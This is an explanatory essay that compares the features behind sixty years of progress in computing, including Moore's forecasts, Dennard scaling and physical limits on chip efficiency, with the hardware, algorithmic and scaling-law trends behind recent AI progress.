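# Does AI share the features that kept computing improving for sixty years?

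## Sixty years of progress in computing and the proposed explanations

Computers run on integrated circuits, or chips. Each chip is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the small electrical switches used for logic and memory. For about six decades, engineers have made these circuits denser and cheaper. In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, estimated that over 35 years the number of transistors sold per year had grown about 300 million-fold, while their average price had dropped from about a dollar to one five-millionth of a dollar.

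Moore's law is the observation that the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component doubles at a steady pace, at first every year and later about every two years. It is a regularity that people noticed and then worked hard to maintain, not a law of nature. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) can sustain similar progress depends on why computing did. Five explanations recur in accounts of that progress: physics left room for improvement, unit costs fell, demand grew as prices fell, designers could reuse parts, and firms shared roadmaps.

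### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 the trade magazine Electronics asked Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. His article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), is mainly about cost. A simple chip with twice as many components needs much the same silicon and the same package, so the cost per component nearly halves. But every added component adds another chance of a defect, and past some point the falling yield (the share of chips that work) outweighs the saving. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

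Moore drew curves and gave no formula, but a simple one behaves the same way. Let C be the cost of making and packaging a chip and n the number of components on it, and suppose the yield is e^(−n/m), where m is larger for a cleaner manufacturing process. The cost per working component is then C·e^(n/m)/n, which is lowest at n = m. If engineers halve the rate of defects, m doubles, so the chip with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each component costs half as much.

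The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Moore extrapolated the trend another decade, to 65,000 components in 1975. He had little data; the Computer History Museum counts five points, from 1959 to 1964, in the internal paper behind the article. But he also had an engineering argument. He saw no fundamental obstacle to better yields, and the spacing that manufacturers could already achieve would fit 65,000 components into about a quarter of a square inch.

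Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its sources. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines had raised density by a factor of about 32. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of the roughly 65,000-fold growth that yearly doubling implies, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", such as squeezing out the unused space between components. He expected at most another factor of four from this source, because the newest memory designs had almost no empty space left. He therefore forecast a slowdown to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

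The second forecast is the more impressive of the two because it depended on knowing which part of the growth was about to end, but Moore got the timing wrong. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that the slowdown came immediately. He had counted on a line of memory chips, but stray radiation from their packaging turned out to corrupt their data, and Intel never brought the later chips to market.

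The record is also less tidy than is often assumed. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi points out that in 1975 Moore switched from measuring the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component to measuring the largest number on any chip. Tuomi adds that the newest chip on Moore's graph has about 32,000 components, while Moore's calculation assumes about 64,000. Using the lower figure, cleverness contributed a factor of 50. The popular version of the law, in which performance doubles every 18 months, came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, and Moore made an effort to disown it.

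### Dennard scaling, worked through one generation

Packing more transistors into a square millimetre of chip would ordinarily make it produce more heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this for the MOSFET, the type of transistor that nearly all chips now use. Their method divides the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulating layers, by a scaling factor κ. It also multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like the larger one.

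One generation of chips corresponds to a κ of about 1.4, the square root of two.

| Quantity | Changes by | After one generation |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.5, so density doubles |
| Voltage (V), current (I) | 1/κ | 0.7 each |
| Capacitance (C), the charge held per volt | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Switching delay, VC/I | 1/κ | 0.7, so speed rises 1.4 times |
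| Power per transistor, VI | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

A chip of the same size can now do 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many operations per second for the same power. If engineers followed the recipe exactly, ten such generations would multiply the number of operations per second by about 30,000.

Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe with a larger scaling factor, κ = 5. They built transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick, and the measured current curves agreed closely after they rescaled voltage and current by five. They also reported that signals take as long as before to travel along a wire, because a thinner wire has more resistance, and that the small current that leaks through a transistor near its off state does not scale with the other quantities.

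### What ended in the mid-2000s and what continued

Leakage eventually stopped the recipe from working. It rises exponentially as the threshold voltage, the level at which a transistor switches on, falls. The rate of that rise depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported that threshold voltages could fall no further and that supply voltages had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation.

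The scaling factors in the table imply that once voltage stops falling, power density doubles every generation. The energy of one switching event is proportional to CV², so with V fixed it falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation instead of 2.8. Twice as many transistors running 1.4 times faster then give off twice the heat per unit of area. Chips had little margin to absorb this because designers had already raised clock speeds faster than the recipe allowed. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose about 30-fold even while voltages were shrinking roughly in step with dimensions.

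Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only when the work can be divided among them. A program that must do a tenth of its steps in sequence can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors it has.

Density kept improving for longer. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, a blog post, tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years up to 2002. A switch to transistors built as upright fins sustained the trend through most of the 2010s, but density growth has slowed markedly since about 2020. Much of the recent gain in computing power has come instead from processors specialised for AI arithmetic, more compact ways of representing numbers, and packages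 that join several chips. The post expresses doubt that these can deliver the same percentage gain every year, as shrinking transistors did. Modern AI took off in the 2010s, so its hardware has all been developed in this harder period.

Computing grew exponentially at three levels: chips, whole computers and adoption. A stall at any one of them would have held back the others. Whole computers had to improve along with chips, since a fast processor sits idle if memory, communication links or cooling lag behind. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that began before anyone had made an integrated circuit. Adoption had to grow because the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years, so each new generation needs a larger market to pay for it.

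### The five features

Physical headroom is the factor by which a technology can still improve before it meets a limit set by physics. In 1975, when the lines on the newest chips were 5 micrometres wide, Moore judged them far from any limit set by the charge of the electron or the size of atoms. Dennard's recipe was a way to use this headroom. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that adding transistors without the recipe would eventually have melted the chip, though the recipe alone did not guarantee progress. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that chips of the present kind could still become about two hundred times more energy-efficient.

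Moore's own explanation in 1965 was falling unit costs. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) restates the law as a learning curve, in which unit cost drops by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. On a learning curve, cost falls only while cumulative output keeps growing, whereas a decline tied to the calendar would continue no matter how much people bought. Some technologies show negative learning, in which unit cost rises as builders complete more units; nuclear power plants are the usual example.

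In 1995 Moore added elastic demand to his explanation, attributing the industry's progress largely to a technology in which shrinking improved everything at once and to a "fantastically elastic market". Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If it is above one, total spending rises as the price falls. Moore's figures from 2003 allow a rough check. Revenue grew 80-fold while the number of transistors grew 300 million-fold, so revenue per transistor fell by a factor of nearly four million. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. This is not a proper estimate, because the world economy also grew and new products appeared for other reasons, but spending did not shrink as prices collapsed. Sellers also created some of the demand. Moore recalled that his colleague Robert Noyce won over reluctant customers by selling circuits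 for less than the separate parts would cost them, which at the time was also less than the circuits cost to make.

The case for reusable parts goes back to the Electronics article, where Moore suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged functions. The first attempts went badly because, as Tuomi describes, every customer's system needed its own parts, and manufacturers eventually faced several hundred new types a week in batches of 10 to 100. Memory chips and then the microprocessor solved the problem. Software can adapt a single microprocessor design to any number of uses, so a manufacturer can spread the design cost over enormous volumes while programmers bear the cost of each application.

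Shared roadmaps are published timetables of what each future generation of chips will require, so that the makers of tools, materials and designs can prepare for the same date. By 1995 Moore was using a roadmap to 2010 from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. In *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, Bohr (2007), an Intel engineer, describes Dennard's rules, which came earlier, as the roadmap that made improvement systematic and predictable.

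### Why forecasters care about computing

Moore predicted a thousandfold increase in ten years and was about right. Bold extrapolations of an era's leading technology are seldom so accurate. Someone in 1958 who extrapolated the rise in intercontinental travel speed since 1900 would have expected nearly 19,000 kilometres per hour by 2014, but airliners today still cruise at about the same speed as in 1958.

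Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, thinks computing's success misleads forecasters. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, he compares it with slower improvements in the processes modern life depends on. American corn yields have risen by 2 per cent a year since 1950, a rate that doubles them every 35 years. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 per cent a year over the twentieth century, and that of indoor lighting by 2.6 per cent a year from 1881 to 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7 per cent a year.

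Smil hand-picked his cases, and several measure efficiency, which cannot pass 100 per cent and so could not have grown exponentially for long. He also does not count forecasts. His figures are a good argument against treating Moore's law as normal, but they do not show how likely a fast-moving technology is to stall.

Computing also kept improving past the points where people expected it to stop. Around 1960, by Moore's account, industrial engineers at Western Electric calculated that a transistor might eventually cost about 60 cents to build. Moore himself thought the limit would be lines one micrometre wide, and later a quarter of a micrometre, but the industry went on to make lines narrower than either.

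### What a match with the list can show

Observers drew up the five features after the fact, from a single success. The features are even less reliable as explanations if Mollick (2006) is right that people revised Moore's law each time the industry changed, and that these revisions made it look accurate. Tuomi says the law was never valid. This is too strong for the broad trend, since prices fell a millionfold regardless of the exact doubling time, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about explanations that claim to account for the exact pace.

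The features are not independent, either. Shrinking the transistor both used up physical headroom and lowered unit cost. Dennard's paper is evidence of headroom and, on Bohr's reading, also a roadmap. The microprocessor was a reusable part that helped make demand elastic by opening new markets. Suppose that finding any one feature in another technology would double the odds of a long run of progress. Finding all five would multiply the odds by 32 if the features were independent, but only by 2 if they were all signs of one underlying cause.

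For some of these explanations, it is unclear which way the cause runs. A roadmap is easiest to write for an industry that already improves on schedule, and the one Moore used in 1995 came after three decades of growth. The Computer History Museum credits his prediction with giving the industry a yardstick for progress, whereas Tuomi denies that the law drove anything. The same doubt applies to demand. Tuomi thinks supply led throughout and chips improved largely without regard to what end users needed, while Moore thought the elastic market was essential. Both can be right if buyers found uses for chips only once they were cheap, but then elastic demand was partly a result of progress, and nobody could have measured it beforehand.

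A feature that AI shares with computing is therefore weaker evidence of continued progress than it looks. It shows that a mechanism that once sustained progress could work again, but not how likely that is. Estimating the likelihood would require knowing how often the same feature appears in technologies that stalled, which is why nuclear power and air travel are useful comparisons. A missing feature can be stronger evidence, but only if progress depends on it. A technology with no physical room left to improve will stop improving even if it has a roadmap, but one without a roadmap can still improve, as chips did in the 1960s.

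### Terms for AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training examples well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and companies charge by the token. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

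Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better methods, even on unchanged hardware.

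Arguments about whether AI is getting cheaper often mix up two quantities. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a given level of performance at a given date. Frontier cost is the cost of training or running the most capable model of the day. Suppose that last year's best performance cost $10 per million tokens and a newer, smaller model now matches it for $1, while this year's best model cost three times as much to train as its predecessor. The fixed-capability price has fallen tenfold and the frontier cost has tripled, so either figure would be accurate if quoted alone.

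For decades, transistors became cheaper while the equipment for making them became more expensive. In a 1995 lecture, Moore noted that a memory chip with more than four million transistors sold for less than a single transistor had in 1960. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel was founded in 1968, and the price was on its way to $12 million. Growing revenue had paid for the more expensive factories until then, but Moore did not expect that to last. He had come to think that money would limit the pace of progress at least as much as the difficulty of making components smaller.

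## How far chips and algorithms are from their limits

Most technologies act on things whose size people cannot change. An airliner has to lift passengers who weigh about as much as they did in 1958, and a lamp has to give enough light for human eyes. Any minimum size or energy for information is far below the human scale. Any object that reliably stays in one of two states can hold a bit, so a smaller transistor can do the same job as a larger one. The 5-micrometre lines of 1975 were about 10,000 times as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, so engineers could in principle shrink the area of a component about 100 million-fold before reaching that unit.

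AI runs on the same kind of chips as other computing, so its hardware can improve only as much as those chips still can. AI can also improve through better algorithms, whose limits are much harder to estimate.

### Why chips stop short of Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit resets it to a standard state whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

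*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one logic gate in a present chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times Landauer's minimum. Engineers can close only part of that gap.

Transistors use more than the theoretical minimum energy partly because they have to be reliable. A transistor keeps its state behind an energy barrier, which random thermal motion occasionally overcomes. The probability of this falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, and is one half when the barrier is only kT ln 2. A processor with 80 billion transistors, switching more than a billion times a second, needs a far lower probability. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

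One arithmetic operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during each multiplication. Real processors add control logic, so the estimate ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

Chips also use energy to charge or discharge a wire whenever the signal it carries changes. This energy is proportional to the wire's capacitance times the voltage squared. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, and thinner wires help little because they slow the signal. Lower voltage would help a great deal. Transistors run at about 700 millivolts today and in theory can still switch at 36. But at 36 millivolts, a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower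 voltage saves. Ho and colleagues take 100 millivolts as the lowest realistic value.

### How much room is left, and for how long

Ho and colleagues combined these costs in a simple sum:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from a set range to obtain a distribution. They left out leakage, which newer transistor designs have cut by orders of magnitude. With every quantity in the middle of its range, switches and wires each use roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

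The central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, each operation still uses about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a single bit. The maximum limits how much computation a given amount of electricity can deliver, however cheap chips become.

Ho and colleagues compared the limit with the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor released in 2022, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as the number of steps does in long multiplication, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), which gives a range from about 40 to about 1,000 times.

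How long this room lasts depends on how fast chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiled the specifications of 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computation. For the best GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit operations per joule doubled every 1.57 years. Ho and colleagues cite a longer doubling time of 2.7 years, both for computers in general since 2000 and for GPUs that work with 32-bit numbers. The table counts years from the release of the H100.

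| Remaining gain over the H100 | Doublings | Years if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years | Years if it doubles every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 5.3 | 8 | 14 |
| 207 times | 7.7 | 12 | 21 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 16 | 27 |

The central estimate therefore runs out in about 2034 at the faster rate and about 2043 at the slower one.

Judging by the newest chips, the faster rate may already be out of date. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is rated at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,100 watts. Doubling the number of bits usually halves the speed, so the B300 should perform about 2 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. That is only about 1.45 times the figure for the H100 from three years earlier, which implies a doubling time of more than five years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but if chips did improve more slowly, they would also take longer to reach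 the limit.

The B300's distance from the limit also depends heavily on the conversion between 4-bit and 16-bit numbers. The chip performs about 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so a direct comparison in 4-bit operations leaves room for about a 370-fold improvement. Its 4-bit arithmetic is about six times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, not sixteen times.

Chipmakers expected much less improvement than physics allows, at least in the near term. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Ho and colleagues use for several of their ranges, projects that the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. It also projects that supply voltage will fall to 0.6 volts and that the capacitance of wires per unit length will not fall. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, these figures imply that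 the energy spent on each wire will improve by a factor of about 1.7. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic about size, and designers can also reduce the number of switches and wires per operation. Even so, most of the 200-fold gain would have to come from changes outside the roadmap.

The estimate covers only CMOS, the way of building digital logic that nearly all processors use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its author, Tom Davidson, calls rough, also looks at limits beyond CMOS. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Davidson rounds up to 10. Landauer's limit would then allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times what chips achieve today. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle do better, but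 Ho and colleagues say such designs are very hard to implement in digital CMOS.

### Chip improvements that designers can make only once

The speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's best GPUs rose by 69 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025. Intel's desktop processors improved only a little faster in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But Intel's gains came largely from smaller transistors, while much of Nvidia's came from changing what the transistors do.

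Del Sozzo and colleagues find that two changes to Nvidia's GPUs together raised their 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. The first was adding circuits for 16-bit numbers, which are smaller and faster than 32-bit circuits. Before 2016, the GPUs had no such circuits and handled 16-bit numbers at the speed of 32-bit ones. AI models tolerate the rounding that lower precision causes. The second change, in 2017, was adding Tensor Cores, which do little except multiply and add blocks of numbers, the operation that dominates AI. Each of the original Tensor Cores performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, while an ordinary core performs one.

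They do not divide the overall trend between better transistors and better design, but a crude division is possible. Operations per joule grew by 55 per cent a year, which compounds to about 2,800-fold over 18 years. If the tenfold jump used no extra power, removing it leaves a 280-fold gain, or about 37 per cent a year, and lengthens the doubling time from 1.57 to 2.2 years. The 37 per cent still overstates the transistors' contribution, because later Tensor Cores work on larger blocks of numbers.

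Nvidia's own figures depend even more on such changes. The company has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second. The earlier figure is for 16-bit operations and the later one is for 4-bit operations, which are usually four times as fast. The later figure also includes a doubling in speed from skipping zeros, which works if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Without these two changes the gain is about 130-fold, and Tensor Cores account for a good part of that.

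Chip designers have already gone from 32 bits per number to 4, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. Nvidia also made some of the space for AI circuits by cutting back circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI mostly does not. It can reassign that space only once, and 64-bit speed has fallen since peaking with the H100.

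These are all peak figures, which chips often don't reach in use. The rate at which the best GPUs can fetch data from memory grew by only 30 per cent a year, so a program that moves a lot of data may leave much of the extra arithmetic capacity unused.

### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody has found a counterpart to Landauer's limit for software. Mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps needed for some narrow problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. Nobody has proved a minimum for the computation needed to train a model to write software or pass an exam. Some limit must exist, because a given machine can run only a finite number of different programs, but this does not help us estimate it.

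Algorithms have improved greatly in other areas of computing as well as in AI models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace found that, over several decades, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. She regarded these figures as optimistic, since fields with fast progress attract more attention. Hernandez and Brown themselves found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model fell 44-fold by 2019.

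The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and found that the training compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. From 2012 to 2023, that compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

Later estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews them and lists central values from threefold to twentyfold a year, with error bars from barely above 1 to about 300. His own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess also covers post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

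The uncertainty comes from poor data. A common method is to find the models that reached a given level of capability and measure how quickly their training compute fell. But companies often keep training compute secret, so there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a yearly improvement of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Statistical estimates have problems too. Ho concedes that his 2024 paper treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

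The estimates still agree that software has improved quickly. They leave open what caused the improvement, which matters more for whether it will continue.

### Whether better algorithms need more computation

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes algorithmic gains largely to many small changes that add up. If that is right, algorithmic progress resembles the circuit cleverness that Moore described in 1975, because researchers can keep looking for improvements even without more computing power.

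In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much more compute the models needed without each one. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so a model with all of them gained only 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's paper had reported.

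Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the Transformer, a 2017 design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads words in order and keeps a running summary. When the researchers trained both at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

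A simple formula shows why the gap widens. Suppose that a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls as C^(−a) for the LSTM and as C^(−b) for the Transformer, where C is training compute. If an LSTM trained with compute C and a Transformer reach the same error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). The Transformer's advantage therefore stays constant if the exponents are equal, but grows with compute if b is larger than a, even without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that it more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

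The reconstructed total gain, extrapolated to the training compute of 2023, is 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Both effects depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

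The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each token, appear to improve by 63 per cent a year as builders add compute. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer, however, stays constant at twofold. Steady exponential improvement over an old baseline is therefore possible without any algorithmic progress over current models.

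The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations each, but the conclusion extrapolates to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Ho adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence does not explain well. Gundlach and colleagues did not study post-training, where much of the recent effort has gone. Their result is good evidence that scale accounts for much of the measured progress up to 2023, but weaker evidence about progress since then.

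Better data is the main rival explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. Most of the collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so they improved mainly because poor text was discarded. Researchers can exhaust this gain, as they can the gain from lower precision on chips, unless text written by models can extend the supply, which Patel and Han did not test. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

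### How far software could go

Davidson's note for Forethought gives an unusually explicit estimate of the remaining room for improvement. It estimates a possible gain of about 12 orders of magnitude from software and about two from chips of the present kind. It starts from the human brain, which shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible.

The note puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, and the training of a hypothetical GPT-6 at 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would use 100,000 times as much computation to learn, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The brain is also unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they take in teaches them little, and evolution is a blind search under biological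 constraints. The note adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these reasons, which gives a range of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. An improvement of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at threefold a year, or 12 years at tenfold a year.

Each step is open to challenge. The note does not derive the figure of 10²⁴. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach it in about 30 years, but nobody has measured the brain's rate in operations comparable to a chip's, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Counting only a lifetime also leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, while a model starts from random numbers, so some of the brain's apparent efficiency may come from computation that evolution did earlier. No measurement supports the assumption that GPT-6's operations would be as useful as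 the brain's, and the first five orders of magnitude depend on it.

The part of the estimate beyond the brain's efficiency is weaker still. It comes from earlier work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for which Davidson and Houlden (2025) asked various people how much further efficiency might improve and had others review the answers. They give a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of remaining gains, counted from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research, and acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork". The brain is evidence that learning can be more efficient than it is today, but not for any particular number beyond the brain's own efficiency.

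The same rough estimate of the brain's computing rate suggests that the brain's advantage lies less in its hardware than in how it learns. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and about 20 watts, a brain would perform 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about four times as many as a B300 does with 4-bit numbers. Chips at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate would perform nearly a hundred times as many operations per joule as the brain. These ratios would change if the brain's true rate is much higher or lower.

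If an algorithm's value depends on how much compute it runs on, as Gundlach and colleagues' finding suggests, the remaining room for software improvement does too, and 12 orders of magnitude may be available only to someone with vastly larger computers. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until more computing power arrived. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this. But to the extent that they depend on it, software cannot make up for a slowdown in chips, and continued progress requires either more efficient hardware or much more of it.

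## How much computation and data each gain in AI capability takes

AI developers have mostly relied on more hardware. Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips halved the silicon area and power that a transistor needed, whereas each generation of AI models has needed more parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), more text and far more computation. According to *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, GPT-3 with 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵, or roughly 70 times more at each step.

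Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, or some 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. Even if operations per joule keep growing by 55 per cent a year, each yearly fivefold increase in operations takes about 3.2 times as much electricity.

### What scaling laws predict

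Developers were willing to enlarge their models because they could estimate the benefit in advance. They usually measure a language model's error by its loss, which would be zero for a perfect predictor. To calculate it, they take −ln p for each token in a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token based on the tokens before it, and average the results.

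In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute is about 6ND.

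The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Case | Training compute | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla as trained | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 7.7 times the parameters, 11.9 times the data | 91 times | 0.042 | 0.082 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | unlimited | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |

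Halving the reducible error, the part of the loss above E, takes about 91 times as much computation and lowers the total loss by only 6 per cent. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found different constants, which put the increase in computation at about 50 times.

An earlier scaling law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, gave much worse returns. It had no E term, and the loss fell as C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. Part of the difference is that, under a formula without a floor, all the unpredictability of text counts as error that computation could eventually remove, so progress looks very slow. With Hoffmann's floor, the reducible error falls faster, but no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because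 half of that is below the floor of 1.69.

### The scaling paradox

Ord's essay starts from Kaplan's exponent for how loss falls with compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed rose that steeply, yet AI has improved remarkably quickly. Ord explains this by separating progress per year from progress per unit of resources. Yearly progress has been impressive because developers increased the resources so fast. On this view, scaling laws are valuable because they are reliable, even though the returns they describe are poor.

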